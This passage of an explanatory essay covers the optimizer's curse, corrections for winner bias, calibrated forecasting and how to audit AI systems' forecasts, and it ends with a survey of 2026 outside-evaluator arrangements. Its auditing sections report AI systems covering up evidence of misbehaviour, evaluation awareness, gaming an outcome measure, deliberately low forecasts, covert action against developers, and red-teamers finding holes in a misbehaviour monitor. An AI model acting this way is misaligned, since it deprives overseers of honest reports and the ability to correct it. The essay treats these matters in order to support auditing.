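If the true distribution is in the collection, the agent has allowed for it in step 3, so no decision's true cost can exceed its prediction, however the agent chooses. The agent can therefore be disappointed only if the observed frequencies lie further than r from the true distribution. There are at most (T + 1)^d possible sets of frequencies, and each one that far away has a probability of at most e^(−rT), so the probability of disappointment is at most (T + 1)^d e^(−rT).

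For small r, this adds a margin of about √(2r) times the cost's standard deviation to a decision's average cost. With two scenarios and 1,000 observations, the bound falls to 5% when r is about 0.017, which means a margin of 0.18 standard deviations. With ten scenarios, a 5% bound requires a margin of 0.38 standard deviations. If the agent with two scenarios keeps the 0.18 margin and collects another 1,000 observations, the bound falls from 5% to about one in 100 million.

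Van Parys and colleagues also proved that this caution isn't wasteful by their standard. Any other method that predicts a lower cost, even for one possible set of frequencies, must have a disappointment probability that shrinks more slowly under some true distribution. (The proof covers methods whose predictions vary continuously with the frequencies.)

This protection makes the agent's forecasts too pessimistic on average, so the agent doesn't have observed unbiasedness. The margin can also change its choice. Suppose one decision has an average cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average cost of 9.9 with a standard deviation of 5. With the margin of 0.18 standard deviations, the agent predicts costs of 10.2 and 10.8 and picks the first decision, although the second had a lower average cost in the data.

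The bound assumes independent observations, a finite list of scenarios and a known cost for every decision in every scenario. *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, 2020) extended the optimality result to other kinds of data, for which the set of plausible distributions has a different shape. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) covers data in which each observation depends on the one before. It describes low cost and low disappointment as directly competing goals.

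### Testing a policy on randomised data

If past actions were assigned at random, an evaluator can use inverse probability weighting to estimate the outcomes a new policy would produce. This method reweights the people who received the action the policy recommends.

Suppose a hospital treated 1,000 patients, half of them under 50. A lottery gave each patient drug A with probability 80% and drug B with probability 20%. A model fitted to other data recommends A for the younger patients and B for the older ones, and forecasts that 70% will recover. In the hospital's records, 240 of the 400 younger patients who received A recovered, as did 30 of the 100 older patients who received B.

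1. Each younger patient who received A represents 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, so the 240 recoveries count as 300.
2. Each older patient who received B represents 1/0.2 = 5 patients, so the 30 recoveries count as 150.
3. The estimated recovery rate under the policy is (300 + 150)/1,000 = 45%.

The estimated disappointment is therefore 25 percentage points. The plain recovery rate among the 500 matching patients is 54%, which is too high because most of them are young.

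For n patients, the estimate is

(1/n) × sum of (match × outcome / e)

where match is 1 if the patient received the recommended action and 0 otherwise, and e is the probability of receiving it. A match happens with probability e, and the formula then divides the outcome by e, so on average each patient contributes exactly the outcome that the policy would have produced. The estimate is unbiased whatever the agent's prior or model, as long as the evaluator knows the probabilities and every recommended action had some chance of occurring. One patient's treatment must also not affect another patient's outcome.

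The method's drawback is that its estimates are noisy. In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If the lottery had given drug B to only 2% of patients, each older patient who received it would count as 50 patients, and the margin would be about 17 points. For the same reason, the method's estimates varied too much to be useful in the refugee-matching simulation by Bastani and colleagues.

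The records used to evaluate the policy must also not be the ones used to choose it. If someone evaluates thirty equally good policies this way and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the policy that scores highest will look about 6 points better than it is. The method removes the model's bias, but avoiding the optimizer's curse also requires a final evaluation on fresh data.

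### Correcting the estimate of a winner

When fresh data aren't available, a statistician can instead work out what can be inferred from the winning estimate, given that it won. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) show how to do this in *Inference on Winners* for normally distributed estimates with known variance.

Return to the three restaurants with average reviews of 8.2, 7.3 and 6.8, and suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The first restaurant could win only with an estimate above 7.3. Given that it won, its estimate follows a normal curve with everything below 7.3 cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value μ for which half of the remaining probability lies above 8.2:

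[1 − Φ(8.2 − μ)] / [1 − Φ(7.3 − μ)] = 1/2

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The solution is 7.8. The same equation with 0.025 in place of 1/2 gives 3.9 as the lower end of a 95% interval, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary interval.

Over all the repetitions in which this restaurant wins, the corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true values are. This guarantee applies to the median error, not the average, so the average disappointment may not be zero.

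The correction can be unreliable when two options nearly tie. If the second restaurant's reviews had averaged 8.1, the corrected estimate for the first would be 1.4. An estimate just above the cut-off suggests a low true value but gives little information about how low. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method by default. It first computes a wide interval that is valid however the winner was chosen, here 8.2 plus or minus 3.1, and keeps the correction inside it, so the estimate can't fall below 5.1. However, the accuracy of the hybrid's interval is guaranteed only on average over the options that might win, and its estimate is only approximately median-unbiased.

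They applied both methods to JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for American school dropouts at 13 sites in the 1980s. A centre in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, while the other sites showed little effect. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135.

Although this resembles the optimizer's curse, San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that correcting for the curse changed its estimate by at most $3. The curse could have been large, since in simulations based on the trial the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. The corrected forecasts for the new sites included only positive effects, and Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programme's effect really was different there. They had to reconstruct the trial's standard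 errors from incomplete reports, but the conclusion held under plausible changes to them.

The corrections mattered more in a study of neighbourhoods that seem to improve children's later incomes. Averaged over 50 American urban areas, the methods gave these estimates of the advantage of the best-looking neighbourhoods, in percentile points of adult income:

| Method | Average estimate | Average width of the interval |
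|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Valid for the particular winners | 8.19 | 21.46 |

They also tried empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data. It reduced the bias but assumed a normal prior, which did not fit perfectly. In simulations, its intervals contained the true value as little as 1% of the time in some areas and over 80% of the time in others.

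A simpler correction is to choose with half of the data and estimate with the other half. In the JOBSTART simulations, this reduced the average benefit of the selected site by $514, or about a quarter, because choosing with only half the data led to worse selections. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticizes methods that add random noise to the selection for the same reason. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) extends these corrections to several winners at once, for example to estimate the true performance of the models that score best on a benchmark.

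Berman and colleagues compared many of these corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. When two treatments had similar value, the least biased method was cross-fitting, in which the researcher uses each half of the data to pick a winner, estimates that winner's value from the other half, and averages the two estimates. When one treatment was much better, the uncorrected estimate did best. They also warn that a correction can add so much noise that a firm can no longer tell whether the winner beats what it already has.

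### Correcting the cost of an optimised decision

Many decisions involve choosing a quantity, such as how much stock to order, so there is no short list of options with a runner-up. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gives a formula for estimating the bias in such cases.

Suppose a baker orders the same number of cakes every day, and the loss is the squared difference between the order and the demand. Demand has a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100. With 20 days of records, the order that would have minimized the total loss is the average demand over those days.

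1. On the 20 recorded days, this order costs 100 × (1 − 1/20) = 95 a day on average.
2. On future days, it costs 100 × (1 + 1/20) = 105, because the recorded average differs from the true one.
3. The gap is 2 × 100/20 = 10. The baker doesn't know the true variance, but if she uses the recorded cost of 95 in its place, she estimates a gap of 9.5 and forecasts 104.5.

The general formula does the same for other smooth cost functions. It measures how much the decision responds to each observation and how much that response lowers the recorded cost. The error remaining after the correction shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

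The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data, optimises on the rest and measures the cost on the part left out. If the data were split into five parts, the baker would set each order from only 16 days and forecast about 106, which is slightly too high. Leaving out one day at a time is more accurate but means solving the problem 20 times. Iyengar and colleagues solve it only once, but they need to know the cost function and the decision rule, and cross-validation doesn't require either.

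They tried the formula on an investment problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, using it to choose the degree of caution in a distributionally robust method. The plain average underestimated the cost, and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it. The formula's estimate was close enough to the true cost to identify the best setting. Like the other corrections, the formula assumes that future observations come from the same distribution as past ones.

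### Forecasts calibrated on any sequence

Some online methods make no assumption about the process. Oakes's result that no prior is calibrated everywhere depends on a process that reacts to the forecast. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing each forecast at random, so that the process may react to the probabilities of the various forecasts but not to the one drawn. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration this way however the process behaves. In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart describe some of the procedures as extremely simple.

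One version divides the forecasts into ranges, such as 30–40% and 40–50%, and keeps a score for each. If it has rained too often for the first range and too seldom for the second, the forecaster picks between them at random:

1. Count how many more rainy days the lower range has had than a 40% chance would imply. Suppose the excess is 6.
2. Count how many fewer the upper range has had than a 40% chance would imply. Suppose the shortfall is 3.
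3. Pick the lower range with probability 3/(6 + 3) = 1/3 and the upper one with probability 2/3.

If it rains, the lower range's excess grows by 0.6 with probability 1/3, and the upper range's shortfall shrinks by 0.6 with probability 2/3. Weighted by the existing errors of 6 and 3, the expected changes are +1.2 and −1.2. If it stays dry, they are −0.8 and +0.8. The two changes cancel in both cases, so no weather can make the errors build up quickly. If some range has neither an excess nor a shortfall, the forecaster uses that one. Otherwise, two neighbouring ranges like these must exist, because it can't rain too seldom for the lowest range or too often for the highest.

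With m ranges and t days, the expected gap between the frequency of rain and the range forecast, averaged over all days, is at most √(m/t). For ten ranges, this bound is 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and about 3 after 10,000.

An agent can apply this guarantee to its own actions if it chooses an action first and then forecasts whether that action will succeed. The choice may depend on anything the agent knows, including the past record. But if the agent draws random forecasts for all its options and picks the option with the highest forecast, the outcome depends on the draw, and the guarantee no longer applies.

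A forecaster can become calibrated this way without knowing anything about the weather, so such calibration is not evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart therefore judge forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far each forecast is from how often the event occurs on days with that forecast, and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among those days. A forecaster who recognises patterns in the weather can lower the refinement score.

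A forecaster can also improve calibration without losing expertise by replacing each forecast with the average outcome on earlier days that had the same original forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, for any sequence of outcomes. For the agent that bets on a fair coin while believing the coin is biased, this soon changes forecasts of about 0.75 to about 0.5.

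Dawid's coherent forecaster could not accept this correction, because he believes that his original forecast already reflects the record. Foster and Hart's method requires only prompt feedback and a limited set of original forecasts, not this belief. The simple version of their method can produce miscalibrated forecasts, but they give a randomised version that keeps the improvement and is calibrated.

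### What each guarantee averages over

The methods differ from the Bayesian guarantee, and from one another, in what they promise and in which average the promise concerns.

| Method | Promise | What the average or probability covers | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior mean | Expected disappointment is zero | True values and data, weighted by the agent's own probabilities | The agent's model, which may include change |
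| Decision calibration | Forecast and actual loss agree on average | Cases in a population | The population and its outcomes |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | The forecast is rarely too hopeful | Datasets, for any true distribution | The distribution of scenarios |
| Inverse probability weighting | The policy's estimated value is unbiased | People, random assignments and outcomes | The population and the effects of the actions |
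| Correction for winners | The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low | Datasets, with true values fixed | The winner's true value |
| Correction for optimised decisions | The estimated cost is nearly unbiased | Datasets from one distribution | The distribution of the data |
| Randomised online forecasts | Forecasts match frequencies in the long run | Rounds of one record and the forecaster's random draws | Nothing, but feedback must continue |

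The Bayesian's expectation applies to the dataset the agent has actually seen. Most of the other methods' guarantees average over datasets it might have seen, and these methods can give strange answers for the one it has. For example, if the restaurant with reviews averaging 8.2 has a runner-up at 8.1, the correction for winners gives 1.4, which few diners would believe. Over all the repetitions in which that restaurant wins, the corrected estimates are still as likely to be too high as too low. A Bayesian diner with independent priors for the restaurants would forecast 7.6 whatever the runner-up's reviews were, and would do better if her prior were right.

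Most of the prior-free guarantees no longer hold when conditions change. Suppose a decision-calibrated model forecasts a gain of 0.2 for every patient it recommends for treatment. Half of these patients come from a clinic where the true gain is 0.3 and half from one where it is 0.1, so the forecast is right on average. If the second clinic later supplies 90% of the patients, the average gain falls to 0.12, even though the gain at each clinic is the same as before. JOBSTART shows the same limitation in practice, since the estimate for San Jose, even after correction for selection, failed to predict the results elsewhere.

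With the robust method, the chosen decision's expected cost can't exceed the prediction if the new distribution of scenarios is still within distance r of the recorded frequencies. After a larger change, the expected cost can exceed the prediction, and the agent may not know how large a change to expect.

The online guarantee holds under any change, but only as an average over the whole record. If an agent's forecasts are right for 900 rounds and then too high by 0.5 for 100, its average disappointment is 0.05. The procedure must correct such an error over a longer record, but someone who relied on the agent during those 100 rounds would have received 0.5 less than forecast each time.

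A Bayesian can model possible changes before they happen and lower its forecasts accordingly. For example, a job-training agency might expect a programme to lose half its effect when moved to another city. No trial at the original site can confirm that figure, so the adjusted forecast again depends on the agency's prior.

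## Which guarantee matters when auditing or trusting an AI system

Suppose the job-training agency asks a foundation to fund its programme in the new city, forecasting that the programme will keep half its effect there. The agency has no better figure to act on, but the foundation will bear the cost if the forecast is wrong and may not share the opinion behind it. Anyone who relies on an AI system's forecasts is in the same position as the foundation.

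### What an agent can require of itself

An agent can act only on its own beliefs. It doesn't know the true process, so telling it to match its forecasts to that process adds nothing to telling it to use its evidence well. But it can require its forecasts to match what it actually expects.

Suppose the diner forecasts 7.6 for the first restaurant but expects to be disappointed by 0.5, so her real expectation is 7.1. A friend then offers her a dinner at home that is certainly worth 7.3. She should go out if she uses the forecast and stay in if she uses the expectation. Lowering the forecast to 7.1 removes both the conflict and the expected disappointment.

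A systematic failure of subjective unbiasedness therefore reveals a fault in the agent. The agent may be basing its choices on badly computed posterior means, or reporting a figure to other people that it doesn't use itself. If the agent has an explicit prior, an auditor can use simulations to look for such faults before the agent makes any real decision. Most language models have no explicit prior, but an auditor can still check them for contradictions, such as forecasts that change when someone rewords the question.

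This is a low standard for anyone else to rely on, since an agent with a badly wrong prior can meet it perfectly.

### What the person relying on the agent needs

Suppose a scheduling system forecasts 1,000 extra operations a year, and a hospital adopts it, hires surgeons and promises patients dates accordingly. If the system delivers only 600, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, even if the system's beliefs were consistent. The hospital needs observed unbiasedness, which it can check by comparing forecasts with outcomes, without knowing the system's prior or agreeing with it.

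A defender of the subjective standard can correctly reply that the hospital doesn't know the true process either. It has a finite record, and to draw any conclusion about next year it must assume that next year will resemble the record, which is also an opinion. So nobody can be certain of observed unbiasedness when deciding. But the hospital's assumption is much weaker than a full prior over patients, surgeons and operating theatres. People who disagree about all of those can still agree that the next hundred operations will probably be like the last hundred.

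### How the answer depends on the situation

An overseer who shares the agent's prior and its model of the data can adopt the agent's expectation as her own. She only needs to check that the agent computed it correctly. This holds even if she has seen less of the data, because expected disappointment is zero for every dataset the agent might have. It may not hold if she knows something the agent doesn't, for example that the restaurant's chef has just left. Their agreement is also not evidence that either is right.

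An overseer with a different prior has no reason to accept an AI agent's assurance, but she may still want to use its choices. Suppose the agent has succeeded at 40% of the tasks for which it forecast a success rate between 80% and 90%. She can plan for a 40% success rate on similar tasks and keep using the agent if the alternatives do worse.

Observed unbiasedness is useful over a long run of similar decisions because an auditor can test it by comparing the agent's forecasts with the outcomes. Someone other than the agent has to judge the results, because an ideal Bayesian that receives feedback is always certain of its own long-run calibration, as Dawid showed.

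When an agent faces a single irreversible decision and has no record, an overseer can't check its estimates against past outcomes. The agent's subjective guarantee still applies, but she has little reason to rely on it unless she accepts the agent's prior. She can instead work out how wrong the prior would have to be to change the decision.

Suppose an AI system recommends a dam that will cost $60 million and whose benefits engineers estimate at $100 million. The system's prior for the benefits is centred on zero, for simplicity, and it gives the estimate a weight of 0.8, so it forecasts benefits of $80 million. The dam is worth building if the correct weight is above 0.6. For normal distributions, this means that the variance of the errors in such estimates is less than two thirds of the variance of the true benefits. The overseer only has to decide whether estimates for dams are that accurate,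 not whether 0.8 is correct, and records of other dams may help. If nobody knows, a smaller dam or a delay may be better, because either leaves room to correct a mistake.

### Running an audit

For repeated decisions, an auditor can test for disappointment in four steps:

1. Before the first decision, the auditor fixes the outcome measure, the date on which she will measure each outcome, and how she will treat missing outcomes.
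2. Before each action, the system logs its forecast, the option it has chosen and the number of options it searched.
3. When the outcome arrives, the auditor subtracts it from the forecast. She scores only the actions that the system chose.
4. She averages these differences over the whole record, then within groups that she defined in advance by the size of the forecast and the number of options searched.

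The system must not be able to edit the log. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that log AI systems' actions as critical to security, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Fixing the measure in advance stops anyone from picking whichever outcome makes the forecasts look best. Users' impressions are a weak substitute for a measured outcome. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic that drew on a survey about the use of Anthropic's Claude models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that in earlier research it had struggled to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

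The auditor scores only chosen actions because errors that average out over all the options may not average out over the chosen ones. The groups help her find the cause of a shortfall. If the system's forecasts are all too high by the same amount, the shortfall will be about the same whether it searched three options or a thousand. If the system gives noisy estimates too much weight, the shortfall will grow with the number of options and will be largest among the highest forecasts.

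### How many decisions an audit needs

The number of decisions an auditor needs depends on how large a shortfall they want to detect, relative to how much disappointment normally varies between decisions. Let δ be the average shortfall, measured in standard deviations of that variation. In the same units, the average disappointment over n independent decisions has a standard error of 1/√n.

Suppose the auditor raises an alarm when the average disappointment exceeds 1.645/√n. A system with no true shortfall will trigger a false alarm 5% of the time. A system with a shortfall of δ will trigger the alarm 80% of the time if δ lies 0.842/√n above the threshold. Therefore

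δ = (1.645 + 0.842)/√n, so n = (2.487/δ)²

For a shortfall of 0.3 standard deviations, n is about 69. If the diner's evenings vary around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 points on her ten-point scale, this shortfall is 0.6 points. At one dinner a week, the audit would take 16 months.

| Average shortfall, in standard deviations | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 619 |
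| 0.2 | 155 |
| 0.3 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 25 |

These figures apply to one test. To look for a shortfall of 0.3 in each of four groups, the auditor needs 69 decisions per group. She also has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, because she is in effect picking the worst of four noisy averages. Testing each group at the 1.25% level brings that chance back to about 5%, but requires 106 decisions per group, or 424 in all.

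A system that passes an audit may still have a shortfall. If its average disappointment over 69 decisions is exactly zero, the 95% upper bound on the true shortfall is 0.2 standard deviations.

The formula also assumes that no single outcome dominates the average. It fails for the lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 1%, because 69 such tickets have a 50% chance of winning nothing. An auditor who saw 69 losing tickets could not tell whether they were fairly priced or worthless. If the tickets were fairly priced, the chance of seeing only losses would not fall below 5% until she had seen 299 of them.

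If each decision has a chance p of disaster, the chance of n decisions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to about 5% when p is 3/n, so a record of n decisions with no disasters gives a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. After 100 decisions the bound is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. To support a claim that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 decisions, an auditor needs about 30,000 decisions without one.

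Suppose each decision normally gains 1, as the system forecasts, but a disaster loses 1,000. After 1,000 decisions without a disaster, the average disappointment on record is zero. That record is compatible with a disaster rate of 0.3%, at which each decision would lose about 2 on average. The lower the disaster rate an overseer needs, the more she must rely on knowledge of how the system works.

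### What a good record can hide

Shared errors are the most common reason for trusting a record too much. Sixty-nine decisions by copies of one AI model, in one hospital and one winter, are not independent tests. If their disappointments have a pairwise correlation of just 0.05, they provide as much information about the average disappointment as 16 independent decisions would. More decisions collected under the same conditions can never raise that number above 20, so the auditor needs decisions from other hospitals and seasons.

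A system can also meet its forecasts by changing what the measure records. Suppose it forecasts how many patients will return to hospital within a month and keeps that number down by making readmission difficult. Its forecasts match the measure even though the patients are worse off. To detect this, the auditor could examine a random sample of patients using a second measure that the system has never had a reason to influence.

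The cases in an audit may also differ from those the system meets in use. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw a risk that this had weakened the results of the alignment assessment. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that more remained undetected. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Auditing real decisions reduces this problem, but the auditor has to let the system make those decisions first.

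A supplier who pays a penalty for every shortfall has a reason to forecast too low. A system that lowers all its forecasts by 0.3 standard deviations will pass a test that looks only for overestimates, while its users turn down options that were worth taking. A test for errors in both directions requires 88 decisions instead of 69. The buyer can also improve the supplier's incentive by penalising the squared error, because the supplier minimises its expected squared error by honestly reporting its posterior mean.

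Forecasts that are too low are harder to catch when they concern rejected options. A system that favours one company's drug can forecast a benefit of 2 for a rival drug whose true benefit is 8. Doctors will then never prescribe the rival, so the error won't appear in a record of chosen actions. Where either drug would be acceptable, the hospital could randomly assign the rejected one to a small share of patients and score those cases separately.

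A system can forecast its results accurately and still make poor choices. To estimate its regret, an auditor needs a comparison, such as the results of doctors or other systems on similar patients. A system with the wrong goal can also make perfect forecasts. For example, a system that picks news articles to attract clicks may forecast the clicks exactly while its readers become less well informed.

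### Buying the system with the highest forecast

A buyer choosing among AI systems can be subject to the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten suppliers each forecast how often their system will complete the buyer's tasks, and all ten systems would succeed equally often. The forecasts are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so if the buyer picks the system with the highest forecast, it will fall short of that forecast by 7.7 points on average.

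An audit of all the bids from any one supplier would find no bias. The shortfall would appear only among the winning bids.

If the systems really differ, the highest forecast partly reflects a better system. When true success rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest forecast averages 10.9 points above the mean of all ten systems. On average, the chosen system is about 5.4 points better than the mean and falls short of its forecast by the other 5.4.

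Choosing a system by its trial results has the same effect. If ten systems each succeed half the time and attempt 100 tasks, the best result will also be about 7.7 percentage points too high on average, so the buyer should test the winner again on fresh tasks.

### Which Bayesian is most confident

Both random errors and wrong models can cause this problem. *Competing Models* (Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues, 2019) studies competitors who are all exact Bayesians with the same data but differ in which explanatory variables they think matter. It finds that a competitor with the wrong model can win. The competitors bid for an asset, such as advertising space, whose value depends on how well its owner can predict something, such as customers' preferences. The owner receives a fixed sum minus the squared prediction error, so the competitor who expects the smallest error bids the most.

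Each agent's expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = expected variance of the noise + uncertainty about the coefficients

An agent who considers only a few variables has few coefficients to learn, so her uncertainty about them shrinks quickly as data arrive. She treats the effects of the variables she left out as noise, which eventually raises her estimate of the noise. With little data, however, that estimate stays close to her prior, and she doesn't discover how much she is missing.

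For example, suppose ten uncorrelated variables matter about equally, and everyone correctly believes that the noise has a variance of 1. One forecaster uses a single variable and another uses all ten. Before seeing any data, both expect a squared error of 2. After ten observations, the first expects 1.09 and the second expects 1.50. The first wins the auction, but if the true effects come from the second forecaster's prior, the winner's squared error will average 1.98. The second forecaster would have averaged 1.50, as expected.

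When the agents know the variance of the noise, as they do here, more data doesn't solve the problem. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved that for any model and any amount of data, an agent who uses only some of that model's variables could be more confident than one who uses them all. When the agents have to estimate the variance, the result depends on how much data they have. With a single observation, the winner always uses just one variable, if every one-variable model has an agent using it. With a very large dataset, an agent who omits a relevant variable almost never wins, as long as some competitor includes all the relevant ones.

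Models with superfluous variables can still rank highest. They fit the past data slightly better by chance, and this can outweigh the extra uncertainty about their coefficients. The ranking resembles the Akaike information criterion, a standard method for comparing statistical models, but penalizes each extra variable half as much.

In a simulation, 63 agents competed in auctions, each with a model that used a different subset of six variables. Only five of the variables mattered, so 61 of the agents left out at least one relevant variable. On small datasets, incorrect models with few variables won. As the datasets grew towards 50 observations, the correct model won more often, but the model that also included the irrelevant sixth variable still won some auctions.

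This auction has no winner's curse in the usual sense. All the bidders have the same data, so the winner learns nothing from winning and has no reason to lower her bid. But a seller who knew which variables mattered would still expect her to be disappointed. In an earlier version of their paper, Montiel Olea and colleagues compared this to entrepreneurs' tendency to be optimists, which could arise because optimists are more likely to start businesses rather than because starting one makes people optimistic.

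The small-sample results assume linear relationships and a convenient family of priors, so they don't show how strong the effect would be among AI systems. But they give a buyer reason to be wary of the most confident system when there is little data. That system may be confident because it has left out some possibilities, so the buyer should ask what those are before comparing forecasts.

### What outside evaluators could examine in 2026

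A hospital can audit the decisions it makes with an AI system, but only the developer can give access to what happens inside its company. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Access went further in 2026. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in May, for example, it could use five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR used this material to dispute Anthropic's argument, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

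In February and March, METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. This lets readers judge how much the redactions might have changed the result.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which would publish its own results. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report that drew on Reuters. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it cannot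 veto the findings.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. An evaluator with this access could compare forecasts with outcomes for work done inside Anthropic. It would probably need a customer's help to do the same for that customer's decisions.

Not every evaluator received these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the first tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, began in that tier. If a company can withhold unfavourable reviews, readers should treat the published ones like trials from a drug company that publishes only its successes. NDTV also reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which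 removes one conflict of interest, but the company still chooses who evaluates it.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. According to the announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered access to saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needed. METR was to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce was to look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

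OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list.

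The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. That criticism is fair, judging by the published terms. An auditor scoring forecasts needs logs more than office messages. But employees may be the only people who can tell the auditor that a log omits some decisions, or that a team changed its outcome measure halfway through.

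Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

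Apollo's team of six has four months to assess whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers. One claim it will test is that the models have not attempted this during internal use. This claim is about the absence of rare events, so the 3/n bound applies. Suppose an assessor examined 3,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and found no attempt. The 95% upper bound would be one attempt per 1,000 sessions, so a company that ran a million sessions could still have had 1,000 attempts.

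That bound assumes the assessor would recognise every attempt. If she would miss half of them, the bound doubles to one in 500. Apollo will therefore also assess whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Some attempts may escape detection. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities.
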